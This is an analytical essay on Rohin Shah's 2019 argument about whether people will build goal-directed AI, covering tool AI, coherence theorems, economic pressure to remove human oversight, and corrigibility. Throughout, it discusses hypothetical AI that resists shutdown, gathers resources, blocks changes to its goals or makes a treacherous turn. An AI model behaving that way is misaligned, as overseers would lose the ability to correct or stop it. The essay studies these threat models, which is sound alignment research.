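# Rohin Shah's "Will Humans Build Goal-Directed Agents?" and the economic pressure toward AI agents

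## Tools, agents and coherence arguments before 2019

Rohin Shah, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, published the essay *Will humans build goal-directed agents?* on the AI Alignment Forum in January 2019. He asked why anyone should expect advanced AI systems to pursue goals, when they might instead answer questions, follow instructions or copy what people do. He answered that people would probably build goal-pursuing systems by default, because people state what they want as goals and because reinforcement learning, the training method he thought most likely to produce superhuman AI, aims to produce agents that pursue goals. He did not think this made such systems inevitable, and he wanted researchers to look for equally capable designs that do not pursue goals.

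The question matters because much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that pursue goals. A very capable system with a slightly wrong goal could do enormous damage while pursuing it. Almost any long-term goal also gives a system reason to stay switched on, gain resources and keep people from changing its goal, since each of these would help it achieve that goal. Researchers call these convergent instrumental subgoals. A system without long-term goals would not have these reasons.

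People who expect AI to pursue goals have defended three claims, often without separating them: that intelligence requires pursuing goals, that people will build AI that pursues goals because they want the results, and that people have no good alternative because any other AI would be too weak to compete. By the end of 2018 each claim had its own arguments, which differ a lot in strength.

### What "goal-directed" means

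Shah never formally defined "goal-directed". He explained it with two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One uses minimax, which works through every way the game could continue, assumes the opponent always finds the best reply, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other only looks up its move in a table that covers every board position. If the table lists the moves minimax would pick, the two programs play exactly the same games, and you couldn't tell them apart by watching.

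If the winning rule is reversed so that three in a row loses, the minimax program searches again under the new rule and plays perfectly. The table still lists the old moves, so the second program keeps completing rows and loses to almost anyone. Shah calls a system goal-directed if you can predict its behaviour in new situations by asking what would best achieve some particular goal. After the rule change, you can still predict the minimax program's moves by assuming it is trying to win, but the same assumption gives wrong predictions for the program that uses the table.

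The table could be said to have a goal too, which is to play whatever it lists. Shah excluded goals of that sort, along with "pick actions that begin with the letter A". He counted human well-being as a goal but not a description of one particular policy, and admitted that he had no theory of what separates the two. This leaves a gap in the definition, and the coherence argument depends on how that gap is filled.

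Searching over actions for the one with the best score usually makes a system goal-directed, but it doesn't define goal-directedness. A program that searches for actions beginning with A isn't goal-directed, and many people pursue goals without any explicit goal written into their brains. Gaining power and resources doesn't define it either, because goal-directed systems would do that as a consequence of having goals.

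New situations matter because the argument about risk is mostly about things that have not happened yet, such as the first attempt to switch off a very capable system. A system whose goal is to fetch coffee cannot fetch any while it is off, so you would predict that it resists. There is no similar reason to expect a lookup table to resist. Shah added that the AI systems of 2018 were particularly bad at generalising to new situations. He also suspected that people say "it is trying to win" partly because they don't know how a system works and have no better model of it. If that is the only reason, a forecast that the system will seize power is based on ignorance about the system.

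The table lists good moves because the person who filled it in wanted it to win. The program itself never had to contain that goal.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known early case for AI without goals in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He helped run GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and wrote the essay in 2012 to explain why GiveWell did not recommend the Singularity Institute. The institute was a nonprofit that hoped to build an AI with a "Friendly" utility function, one reasonably in harmony with what humans want. Karnofsky objected that it assumed advanced AI would have a utility function to maximise.

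Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. If you dislike the route, you can change the settings or ignore it. The program has no reason to trick you into taking the route. Karnofsky described tools and agents as two sets of instructions with the same first step, which is to calculate the action that would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while an agent executes the action. He thought that programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all existing software, and that a tool should therefore be the default picture of advanced AI as well.

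The idea appeared about a year before the essay, in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, by Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), which records a call and then several weeks of emails between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype. Karnofsky wrote out the tool as a few lines of pseudocode. The program goes through a fixed list of possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, scores it by what the user asked for, and reports the action with the best score.

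Tallinn's reply of 25 May 2011 already contains the economic objection. He asked whether it wouldn't be trivial to add a loop that used the predictor to maximise an explicit utility function, and Karnofsky answered that it probably would. Tallinn also asked whether, if several groups had such systems, competition wouldn't push each of them to cut the time its system spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed but did not think this mattered much. He thought the first reckless owner would probably win with or without a self-modifying AI, and that even a greedy owner would be afraid to let the system loose and would do better to ask it for superweapons and read the answer.

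Karnofsky and Tallinn largely agreed that a short edit could turn a tool into an agent, but they disagreed about whether anyone sensible would make it. In his 2012 essay, Karnofsky considered the objection that a programmer might unleash an agent to beat rivals, which he called the "race for power". He wrote that such a programmer would be ignoring conventional wisdom out of shortsighted greed, and would hardly stop to apply the institute's safety theory. He argued that the right response would be security measures against launching unsafe agents. This is a decent argument about what the institute should work on, but it does not show that people will stick to tools.

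Stuart Armstrong offered a more exotic objection in *Tools want to become agents*. He argued that if you ask a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with your resources, those resources include the tool itself, which may be the cleverest thing you own. For many goals, the best plan is therefore to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. A commenter answered that you can tell a tool to do one finite thing and stop. Armstrong replied that stopping after the suggestion doesn't limit what the tool can suggest. I doubt this objection applies to Google Maps, whose options are all routes. It requires a tool whose list of possible actions includes changes to the tool, and Karnofsky's pseudocode lets the programmer decide what is on that list.

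### Branwen's two replies

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the fullest reply to Karnofsky, makes two arguments, one about economics and one about intelligence. (Branwen dates Karnofsky's essay to May 2013, but this must be wrong because Karnofsky's essay includes an update from September 2012.)

The economic argument begins with what customers want. People want advice about a route only because they want to arrive, preferably without driving, and they accept it as a substitute until a machine can drive them. People in the loop are also slow, and the delay they cause matters more as the machine improves. Branwen appeals to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate the total time.

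Take a job that lasts ten hours, of which the machine's work fills nine and human decisions fill one. Make the machine nine times faster. Its nine hours shrink to one, the job takes two hours, and the overall gain is fivefold. The people, who used to account for a tenth of the time, now account for half. With an infinitely fast machine the job would still take one hour, so the ceiling is tenfold. In general, if the machine does a fraction p of the work and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

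1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster, which for p = 0.9 and s = 9 gives 5.

The owner of this process can now speed it up in two ways. Making the machine ten times faster again would cut the job to 1.1 hours. Letting the existing machine also make the decisions, at nine times human speed, would cut it to about 1.11 hours. Replacing the people therefore saves almost as much time as the faster machine, and it may well be cheaper. Branwen notes that it could be worthwhile even if the machine made somewhat worse decisions than the people did.

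Branwen's examples suggest that human oversight can also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where people play with help from chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players mainly picked among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, wins increasingly came from human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit, some as trivial as a misclick. Branwen grants that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

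This is a good argument that people will let AI systems act, but a weaker argument that the systems will be goal-directed in Shah's sense. Whether a system is a tool or an agent depends on who carries out the action, while Shah's distinction depends on what predicts the system's behaviour in new situations. A program that has learned to copy a clerk's decisions could remove the human hour from the ten-hour job, and Shah would call it an agent that need not be goal-directed. Saving that hour also doesn't require a system that plans over months or years.

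Branwen's other argument is that choosing actions makes a system better at learning and inference, and so more intelligent even as a source of advice. Much of this argument concerns reinforcement learning. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard set-up, in which an agent takes an action at each step and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its objective is to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. Branwen's best-known case is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It first reached professional level through the tool-like task of learning to predict moves in a database of human games. It then reached superhuman level by playing against itself, partly because it could explore positions that were not in the database.

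The advantage of choosing your own questions shows up in simple problems too. Suppose you want to find an unknown cut-off between 0 and 1, and each question tells you whether a given number lies above or below it. If you ask about random numbers, you need on the order of 1,000 answers to locate the cut-off to within a thousandth. If you choose each number, you can halve the remaining range every time by asking about its midpoint, and you need only about ten. Branwen cites the general form of this result, in which the number of examples needed for an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

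But Branwen counts many things as actions, including a network's choices of which parts of its input to focus on, how long to compute, which examples to train on and even how to design its own architecture. A system that does all of these but only displays its answers to a person is still a tool in Karnofsky's sense. AlphaGo's self-play is a stronger case because its actions changed the data the program received, though inside a simulated game.

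Branwen also gives what the essay calls a trivial proof that an agent never does worse than a tool. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, which makes it a tool, and it does better wherever acting helps. Branwen notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploration. One could also accept the proof and still think that agents and tools are equally intelligent. Elsewhere in the essay, Branwen concedes that agents are harder to implement and can need far more computation to train. The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but a company with a deadline has neither. It also compares them only on performance, while Karnofsky's case for tools was about safety.

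### The coherence argument

Coherence arguments seem to make people's choices about what to build irrelevant. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an entity whose preferences violate the axioms of expected utility theory is liable to lose things it values. Maximising expected utility means giving every outcome a number, weighting each number by the outcome's probability, and choosing the option with the highest total. For example, an even chance of 10 or nothing is worth 5, so it beats a certain 4.

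The usual illustration is a circle of preferences. Someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. Starting with an apple, they pay a penny to exchange it for a cherry, another to exchange the cherry for a banana, and a third to exchange the banana for an apple. They are back where they started but three cents poorer, and the cycle can repeat. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices satisfy a few conditions, one of which rules out such circles, chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

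A system much more intelligent than any person could spot any exploitable circle in its preferences that people could spot, and would remove it if that was worth the trouble. To people, then, the system should look like an expected utility maximiser. Many researchers think that such maximisers are dangerous unless their utility function is exactly right. It seems to follow that advanced AI is dangerous whatever its builders intended.

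Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, published in December 2018, rejected the last step. He separated the claim that intelligence alone lets us infer goals from the claim that humans are particularly likely to build goal-directed agents, and attacked only the inference from intelligence. His proof is very short. A policy is a rule that fixes what a system does after any history, where a history is the sequence of its actions and observations so far. Take any policy you like, and define

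U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy earns 1 at every step, and any system that departs from it earns 0 at the step where it departs. So the policy maximises U. Because the policy was arbitrary, every possible behaviour maximises some utility function.

One of Shah's examples is a robot that always twitches. In a two-step version, the robot can either twitch or keep still at each step. Its policy is to twitch regardless of what has happened before, so U assigns 1 to a twitch at either step and 0 to keeping still. The middle column of the table shows the totals.

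| First step, second step | Total under U | Total if a departure forfeits all later payments |
|---|---|---|
| Twitch, twitch | 2 | 2 |
| Twitch, still | 1 | 1 |
| Still, twitch | 1 | 0 |
| Still, still | 0 | 0 |

Twitching twice scores highest, so the robot is a perfect expected utility maximiser. It is also harmless. It won't resist being unplugged, and you can't drain its money through trades. It is easy to confuse with a robot that wants to twitch as much as possible, which might well guard its power supply. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* explains the difference. The harmless robot's utility function assigns 1 to whatever its actual twitching leads to and 0 to everything else, so even a breakdown would count as optimal.

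The right-hand column reflects a technical caveat raised by a commenter who co-wrote the reward modeling paper. Suppose twitching at the first step ends the run, while keeping still lets it continue for two more steps. Under U as defined, a robot that twitches at the first step scores 1. A robot that keeps still once and then twitches twice scores 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so twitching from the start is no longer optimal. The fix is to assign 0 to every later step once the system has departed from the policy. Shah agreed and explained that he had been assuming a run that never ends, where either version works.

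Leike and colleagues had used a similar construction a month earlier for a more hopeful purpose. Let H be the set of histories in which an AI behaves as its user intends. If H is not empty, some reward function makes this behaviour optimal. One such function rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. Knowing that this function exists does not help anyone write it down, just as knowing that U exists does not help anyone predict what a robot will do next.

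A trader who swaps fruit in a circle and ends up three cents poorer looks foolish because we assume that only the fruit and the money matter. If preferences can range over whole histories, the trader could prefer the history with those swaps and payments to every other, and would then have got exactly what they wanted. The theorem constrains behavior more when preferences are over states of the world at a single moment. But Shah saw no reason to assume that an AI system would have preferences of that kind, and the theorem does not provide one.

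The argument about convergent instrumental subgoals also assumes that a system has goals. Stephen Omohundro's 2008 paper on "basic AI drives", a standard source for the argument, defines an artificial intelligence at the outset as a system that has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. Omohundro's reasoning may help predict what else such a system will do, but it cannot be used to determine whether a system has goals. Karnofsky objected to the definition in 2012 because it included the premise he disputed, and Shah quoted it in 2018.

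The coherence theorem by itself rules out no behaviour. Katja Grace (2021) argued that because plenty of behaviour is harmless, any notion of goal-directedness loose enough to fit all behaviour cannot imply danger. Critics later replied that Shah had misunderstood the purpose of coherence arguments, and that training may favour systems that care about outcomes.

None of this makes goal-directed AI unlikely. Shah expected that a system with an explicitly written utility function would usually be goal-directed, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple. He also considered the objection that a twitching robot is not intelligent, and answered that it could be if it contained an excellent model of the world that never influenced its movements. He wholeheartedly agreed that nobody would build such a robot, but replied that this was a claim about what people build, which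 no theorem about rational choice could settle.

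## January 2019: Shah's reasons to expect goal-directed agents

In December 2018, Shah argued that no theorem requires every very intelligent system to pursue a goal. If one did, people could choose only which goal a system pursued, and safety would depend on choosing well. In January 2019, he turned to why people might build goal-directed systems anyway. If people would build them because they are useful, and such systems cause catastrophe by default, researchers could look for other designs that do the same work, or persuade developers not to build the goal-directed kind.

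One commenter wasn't sure that persuasion would help. The commenter argued that if some dangerous AI is coming anyway, a goal-directed one might be weak enough for people to survive an accident with it, and the accident might push governments to act. Shah answered that if developers are already using the alternatives, someone must have convinced most of them that goal-directed AI is dangerous.

### Agents that copy people

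Shah's example of an agent that need not be goal-directed came from imitation learning, which trains a system to act as a demonstrator would. He did not mean to reopen the question of tools versus agents that Karnofsky and Branwen had argued over.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer and long-time writer on AI safety, was not convinced. He argued that if the demonstrator is pursuing a goal, a system copying them in a situation not seen in training has to work out what would serve that goal, as a goal-directed agent does. A system that can't do this handles only familiar cases and seems more like a tool.

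Shah replied that people are only partly goal-directed, so a copy of a person would be only partly goal-directed too. He thought this was enough for his point. He also felt that having a goal of one's own differs from pursuing a goal because someone else has it. Suppose Shah pursues X, and his assistant AI pursues X because he does. If he switches to Y and the AI switches with him, it was aiming at whatever Shah wanted and had no reason to stop him from dropping X.

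A commenter, ESRogs, asked what would make the AI switch away from X, since a network that learned from demonstrations of X and then stopped learning would presumably carry on with X. Shah agreed, and said he meant a system that keeps learning from the person while it runs and is unsure what the person wants. He pointed to the off-switch game, a simple model in which this uncertainty removes the AI's incentive to resist being switched off.

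In a made-up example, an AI thinks its plan is 60% likely to be worth 10 to its user and 40% likely to be worth −10. If it disables its off switch and goes ahead, the expected value to the user is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it leaves the switch alone and the user stops the plan only when it is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. An AI that is trying to do what the user wants should therefore leave the switch alone. The advantage of leaving it alone disappears if the AI is certain that the plan is good, and shrinks if the user often presses the switch by mistake.

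Shah admitted that imitation learning in 2019 did not produce this sort of uncertainty. Such a system might acquire a resource it had never seen, leave it alone or burn it. He also conceded that "goal-directed" might be the wrong word for the property he cared about, which was closer to pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals.

Dai seems to have the stronger argument if Shah's tic-tac-toe example defines "goal-directed". By that standard, a good imitator is goal-directed if the demonstrator's goal is the best guide to what it will do in new situations. Shah could still say that some systems would act without having the dangerous subgoals, but that depends on how they learn.

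### People want help with their goals

The simplest of Shah's five arguments is that people build AI to help them achieve their goals, so they will naturally build AI that has goals. He noted that this shows only that the person and the AI together should pursue the person's goal. But if the AI is much more intelligent than the person, the pair will probably do best when the person delegates nearly every decision to the AI. The AI could then look mostly goal-directed by itself.

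Shah gives the example of an AI that gets around this by planning for one day at a time. Each day, a person decides what it should do, and it plans and acts until the day ends. Suppose the person wants to open a factory within a year. An AI with that goal would lose most of a year's work if someone switched it off in February, so it has a reason to prevent this. The one-day planner might be told to find three possible sites by tonight. It loses nothing if someone switches it off tonight or gives it a different project tomorrow. Many such days could still produce the factory, although only the person would plan for the whole year.

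Within the day, the planner has the same incentives as any other goal-directed system. If someone switches it off at noon, it can't work on its task that afternoon, and any money or computing power it can get by lunchtime will help. Shah thought that very powerful optimisation over a single day was probably unsafe, and used the example only to show that an AI could be extremely powerful without long-term goals. He added that a corrigible agent might be another example, depending on how people end up defining the two terms.

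Kaj Sotala, who had written about how AI might cause catastrophes, replied that competition gives people a reason to hand over more control. The US military wanted to move the operators of robotic weapons from "in the loop", where a person orders each attack, to "on the loop", where a person watches and can intervene. Some missile defence systems already gave their operators only seconds to accept or override a plan. Enemies can also jam the communication links that remote control needs, and bored operators cause accidents.

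Companies have similar incentives. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software fault, yet the industry still trusted algorithms with enormous sums. Sotala thought fear of such losses might restrain established companies, but that start-ups would take the risk to overtake them.

Most of these cases involve decisions that take seconds, and the one-day planner already makes those decisions itself. If it sits idle for ten minutes while a person writes the day's instruction, removing the person saves about 0.7% of the day, so speed alone is a weak reason to remove that last instruction. A stronger reason would be that the AI chooses the day's task better than the person does, or achieves much more when it can plan for a year. Sotala's closest example is a company without people. He wrote that under US law, someone can register a limited liability company, commit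 it to doing whatever an AI decides, and then withdraw.

### Exceeding human performance

A system that pursues a goal can find ways of achieving it that no person has thought of. Shah's example is AlphaGo's move 37, which surprised expert commentators during the 2016 match against Go champion Lee Sedol. He called this a good argument for expecting goal-directed agents, because pursuing goals was one of the few known ways for AI to exceed human performance.

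Shah still thought it worth looking for alternatives to goal-directed agents. An AI could learn how people reason and then reason that way for longer than any person could. Or it could stay unsure of its goal and ask whenever its options were very different, though he noted that this has its own problems.

Dai brought up the approval-directed agent, an idea from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The agent estimates how highly a person would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. People can approve of a move they would never have come up with, so this agent could in principle play a move like move 37.

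Dai thought it riskier than plain imitation, because a search for the highest estimate tends to find actions that the agent has overrated. Shah asked whether predictions of what a person would do could also be wrong. They could, but Dai answered that people consider a fairly narrow range of actions, so a system that copies them is less likely to end up in situations where its predictions fail. This is a fair point, and a problem for anyone who wants a safe move 37, because finding such a move takes the same wide search that finds overrated actions.

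Another commenter asked whether AlphaGo was goal-directed. AlphaGo uses neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions, and combines them with a search through possible continuations. Shah said the search made AlphaGo goal-directed and the networks alone were not goal-directed. He added that AlphaGo would still beat the commenter without the search. A system can therefore be very good at Go without being goal-directed in his sense. But a later version, AlphaGo Zero, trained its network to predict the moves its own search selected. Developers may need a goal-directed process to create a skill even if the finished system can use the skill without one.

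Shah first said that AlphaGo was goal-directed as long as it kept both searching and training, but he dropped the training requirement when the commenter questioned it. His first answer may have been better. If someone reversed the rule for winning, the network would keep evaluating positions by the old rule and misdirect the search until further training corrected it.

### What reinforcement learning aims at

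In the mathematics of reinforcement learning, Shah's best guess at the route to superhuman AI, the agent should choose actions that maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. The sum includes every future step, so an agent that really maximised it would have a long-term goal. Shah saw discounting mostly as a trick to keep the sum finite, and didn't want to rely on it as an argument against long-term goals.

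The agents of 2019 instead repeated behaviour that had worked in training, and usually failed in situations unlike those they had trained on. Shah therefore did not expect a treacherous turn from them, in which a system behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough. Such a turn is by definition new behaviour for the system, so it could not come from repeating past successes.

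Reinforcement learning agents also trained in episodes, so Shah expected that any goals they had would extend only to the end of the current episode. Some jobs would need very long episodes. To train a chief executive in the standard way, you would write a reward function for running a company well, let the agent run companies in many different ways, and reinforce what worked. If one episode lasted five years and training took 10,000 episodes, the agent would need 50,000 years of experience.

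Perhaps an agent with a good model of the world could learn from fragments of a career and generalise to the whole. Shah found this view tenable but doubted that models would generalise well enough. He concluded that training an AI chief executive would probably take something other than standard deep reinforcement learning, and that this other method might not produce a goal-directed system. It also might, of course, and he offered no reason to think it less likely. (He later gave deep reinforcement learning better odds.)

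Dai asked why researchers couldn't simply train agents to search for the best action. Shah replied that they had tried this with model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a model that predicts the results of its actions, then uses it to search for the best sequence of actions. Given enough data and computing power, these agents performed worse than agents without a model. He guessed that the predictions were good only for situations the agent had already experienced, so the search found either a familiar action or a nonsensical one that the model overrated.

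Dai then asked whether ordinary agents might learn to search internally if researchers kept scaling them up. Shah suspected that the environments of the time were simple enough for agents to get by on rules of thumb. He thought rules of thumb would stop being enough at some level of complexity, but did not trust his intuition about what that level was. This concession considerably weakens his answer to the reinforcement learning argument, because it means that agents' behaviour in simple environments is weak evidence of how agents trained on harder tasks would behave.

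Another commenter questioned whether training in episodes limits an agent's goals to the episode, since a network that training selects for earning reward might have a goal that extends into later episodes. Shah replied that training would plausibly weed out such networks. Suppose an episode has ten steps and each step of work earns a reward of 1. An agent that works throughout earns 10, while one that spends four steps saving money for later episodes earns 6, so training favours the first.

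This works only if caring about later episodes reduces reward in the current one. An agent that would prepare for the future, but never has the chance to during training, also receives a reward of 10, so training doesn't favor either agent.

### Animals, prediction and trust

People are the only clear example of general intelligence, and they have goals. Shah considered this very weak evidence that AI systems will be goal-directed, since it is a correlation in a sample of one. Counting animals makes the sample larger, and octopuses help because their evolutionary history and nervous systems are so different from ours. But evolution, which Shah called a relatively stupid blind search, produced all of them, and AI developers can use other methods. The argument made him more wary of using evolutionary search to build AI, but not much more confident that every good AI system must be goal-directed.

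Shah rejected outright the remaining argument, that goals make a system predictable in new situations. If you play chess against Magnus Carlsen, for example, you can't predict his moves, but you can predict that he will win. Shah did not see the appeal of this predictability if goal-directed systems tend to cause catastrophes, because then you would be predicting a catastrophe. He also expected people to know enough about any AI they built to predict its behavior better than they could by assuming it pursues some goal.

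Dai offered other reasons to want a system with an explicit goal. It could protect people's values from drift, corruption or manipulation, and people might trust it more than an AI under the control of a distant stranger. Shah asked whether these reasons amounted to locking in values and to interpretability. Dai said that a system could guard against drift without fixing values permanently, and that being able to read a person's mind might only show you why you shouldn't trust them.

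Dai's other reason was that goal-directed agents could help rivals cooperate. Two groups that don't trust each other could build one agent together, check that its goal combines what both want, and let it act for them. Groups that can do this might outcompete groups that can't. People would want the AI to have a goal because others could inspect it, which they couldn't do with an AI that follows one side's instructions. Shah did not address this reason in his reply, though it adds to the economic case in his five arguments.

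Shah concluded that there were two good reasons to expect goal-directed AI "by default". People can easily phrase what they want as goals, and reinforcement learning is meant to produce goal-directed agents, although its agents did not yet seem goal-directed. He thought that to get the same capabilities without goals, researchers would need ways to build AI that do not rely on maximising a utility function, whether specified or learned. He left open whether such systems could compete.

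### The alternatives and their cost

In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (7 January 2019), Shah suggested exploring three kinds of system. The first takes instructions in ordinary language and interprets them with common sense. If you ask it to fetch coffee and then change your mind, it doesn't stop you, because it understands that you wouldn't want it to. It might learn this from human norms, which Shah thought were much easier to infer than human values. The second is a corrigible AI, for which he deferred to Christiano's account. The third is a collection of limited AI services. One service might spend an hour producing a long-term plan, and another might spend an hour carrying out the next step and leave instructions for whatever runs after it.

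You could describe each of these as a system with a single goal, such as following orders without doing anything people would reliably call crazy. *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* rejects that design because a slightly wrong goal could again be disastrous. Shah wanted the good behaviour to be part of how the system reasons, so there would be no separate goal to get slightly wrong. He did not know how to build such a system and said only that nobody knew enough to rule it out.

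The services idea comes from Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In this picture, AI research gradually automates itself and produces more and more services, each of which does a bounded task, such as translation or developing new services. Together the services could do anything a single superintelligent agent could, so Drexler saw no compelling value in building one. He called the argument that competition would force people to hand over strategic control "surprisingly weak". A battle may need decisions at machine speed, but people could still choose the strategy at their own pace, from excellent options prepared by AI advisers.

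This is a better answer to Sotala than the one-day planner alone, because it explains how people could make good choices about things the AI understands better than they do. But Drexler also wrote that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents. Although he denied that people had to build general agents, he wrote that they probably would unless someone actively prevented it, because so many want to. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after months of conversations with Drexler, called his ideas important but expressed scepticism about many of his conclusions.

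In the comments on the 7 January post, Dai was about equally pessimistic about goal-directed systems and the alternatives. Dai said that researchers already had a body of theory about goal-directed agents and might never find one for corrigible agents. Shah agreed that this lack of theory was the biggest drawback of the alternatives, but thought an informal solution would probably be good enough. Dai also argued that people could be corrupted before they thought of deferring to wiser versions of themselves, whereas an AI could have such deference as its goal from the start. Shah wasn't sure an AI without goals could do something similar.

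Dai's economic argument was that goal-directed agents give you efficiency "for free", while the alternatives must be both efficient and safe, and competition may push them towards goal-directedness anyway. Shah replied that a chance of catastrophe itself makes a system less efficient, so if builders recognise that chance, the alternatives don't have to perform as well to be worth choosing. He admitted that builders might underestimate the danger or be in a race, but hoped that researchers could convince everyone who mattered. He still considered Dai's point significant.

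Suppose a goal-directed system would earn its builder 100 and the alternative 80, and a catastrophe would cost the builder 1,000. With a 5% chance of catastrophe, the goal-directed system is worth 100 − 50 = 50, and the builder should choose the alternative. A builder who thinks the chance is 1% will value it at 100 − 10 = 90 and build it.

Now suppose the builder knows the chance is 5% but would bear only 200 of the loss, while everyone else would bear the other 800. The goal-directed system is again worth 90 to the builder. Better evidence about the risk would not change this builder's mind, but a law that made them pay for the other 800 might.

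## Replies and changes of mind, 2019 to 2026

Within a year of publishing *Will humans build goal-directed agents?*, Shah thought goal-directed AI was more likely than he had when he wrote it. At that time, he had not expected deep reinforcement learning to lead to general AI. In comments from the winter of 2019–20, when forum readers were reviewing the best posts of 2018, he considered this more likely. He also thought it likely, "though not beyond reasonable doubt", that deep reinforcement learning would produce strongly goal-directed systems.

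In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), recorded that August, Shah put the chance of artificial general intelligence within two decades at roughly 50%, and the chance that it would come from essentially current techniques at roughly 30% to 40%. If both happened, he thought it about 70% likely that the result would be a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. But he expected its aims to be a jumble of rules of thumb that nobody could separate into a goal and an intelligence serving it, as is also true of people. He could therefore predict AI that pursues things without predicting that it would maximise expected utility.

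Shah still thought his argument about coherence was sound and important. He was a little sad that it was still important, because he had hoped people would find it obvious once someone had said it. Some readers objected that economic pressure would produce goal-directed AI anyway. Shah replied that this was compatible with his argument, which was only that the coherence theorem does not show that AI will be goal-directed.

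In another comment he described the theorem as a way of writing down choices compactly. Ten possible outcomes make 45 pairs, so a full record of which outcome a system picks from each pair has 45 entries. If its choices never go in circles, a ranking of the ten outcomes contains the same information. The theorem extends this to gambles by giving each outcome a number. The danger depends on which outcome ranks first, and the theorem doesn't determine that.

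Shah also defended one of his alternatives, an AI that carries out instructions as the person means them, against the objection that competition would remove the person. He argued that people could give fewer instructions if frequent ones became too expensive. Instructions could range from telling the AI what to do every minute to telling it once to pursue whatever the person would want after ideal reflection. Better feedback tools and laws that limit competition could keep people from going as far as that single instruction. But he admitted that the field was very focused on goal-directed AI, so he thought researchers should work on making both kinds safe.

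One reviewer doubted that people could keep doing a large share of the planning. The reviewer argued that people who blindly follow an AI's plan because they can't understand it are just an extension of the AI, while people who do understand it could approve it and let the AI carry it out. Shah answered that the ability to plan need not lead to convergent instrumental subgoals, and gave Google Maps as an example. The reviewer replied that Google Maps plans inside a model someone gave it, whereas a general intelligence builds its own model of the world and will learn from any good model that power is useful.

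That reply is right about what the AI would know, but an AI can know that power is useful without seeking it. The danger is that a plan it writes for a person might include gaining power, and the person might not notice. How much human review helps therefore depends on how well the reviewer understands the plan.

### Grace's force toward coherence

Critics mostly accepted Shah's proof. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* called it technically sound but argued that it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, described such a connection in detail, arguing that coherence can make some behaviour much more likely even if it rules none out.

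It can do this because coherence depends on what a system prefers as well as on what it does. Grace imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. The first couple is happy to sit there. In the second, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both couples are behaving the same way, but you'd expect only the second to drive off once they settle the argument.

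Her software example is an assistant that buys you a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. You now pay $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes, so you would have been better off with the first deal. This series of purchases is optimal under some utility function. But if the assistant prefers you to have more money, it has a reason to change how it chooses. So does its developer, and a rival assistant that doesn't waste money has an advantage over it.

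This pressure would tend to make systems more goal-directed as well as more coherent. Suppose a trading program will trade 15 blue balls for a red one and later trade the red one back for 10, although its goals haven't changed. It loses 5 blue balls each time. The obvious repair is to make it value a red ball at a fixed number of blue ones, such as 12. Few repairs would make that exact sequence of losing trades its goal. The repaired program has much the same goals but pursues them more effectively because it wastes less.

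Grace did not conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, since she didn't know how strong the force is. People have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still make inconsistent choices between gambles. A system with nothing like preferences might not be subject to the force at all. The essay *there are no coherence theorems*, published in February 2023, went further and denied that any theorem shows that agents who don't maximise expected utility are liable to follow strategies that are worse than an available alternative. If that is right, the force might stop well short of producing a maximiser, though it would still work against the $6 gym membership.

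Shah told Grace that she had misunderstood which step he was disputing. He thought her argument worked if you assume that a system cares about things and that those things are fairly simple, but he disputed the earlier step from "intelligent" to "cares about things". A superintelligent expert system might not care about anything, and he thought it questionable at best to say that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cared about things.

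Grace then separated two properties that both of them had been calling goal-directed. A system weakly has goals if outcomes sometimes affect its decisions, and strongly has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Her argument now ran as follows:

1. People will build superintelligent machines.
2. These machines will weakly have goals, for various reasons.
3. Anything that weakly has goals has a reason to become more like an expected utility maximiser.
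4. So the machines will come to have goals strongly.

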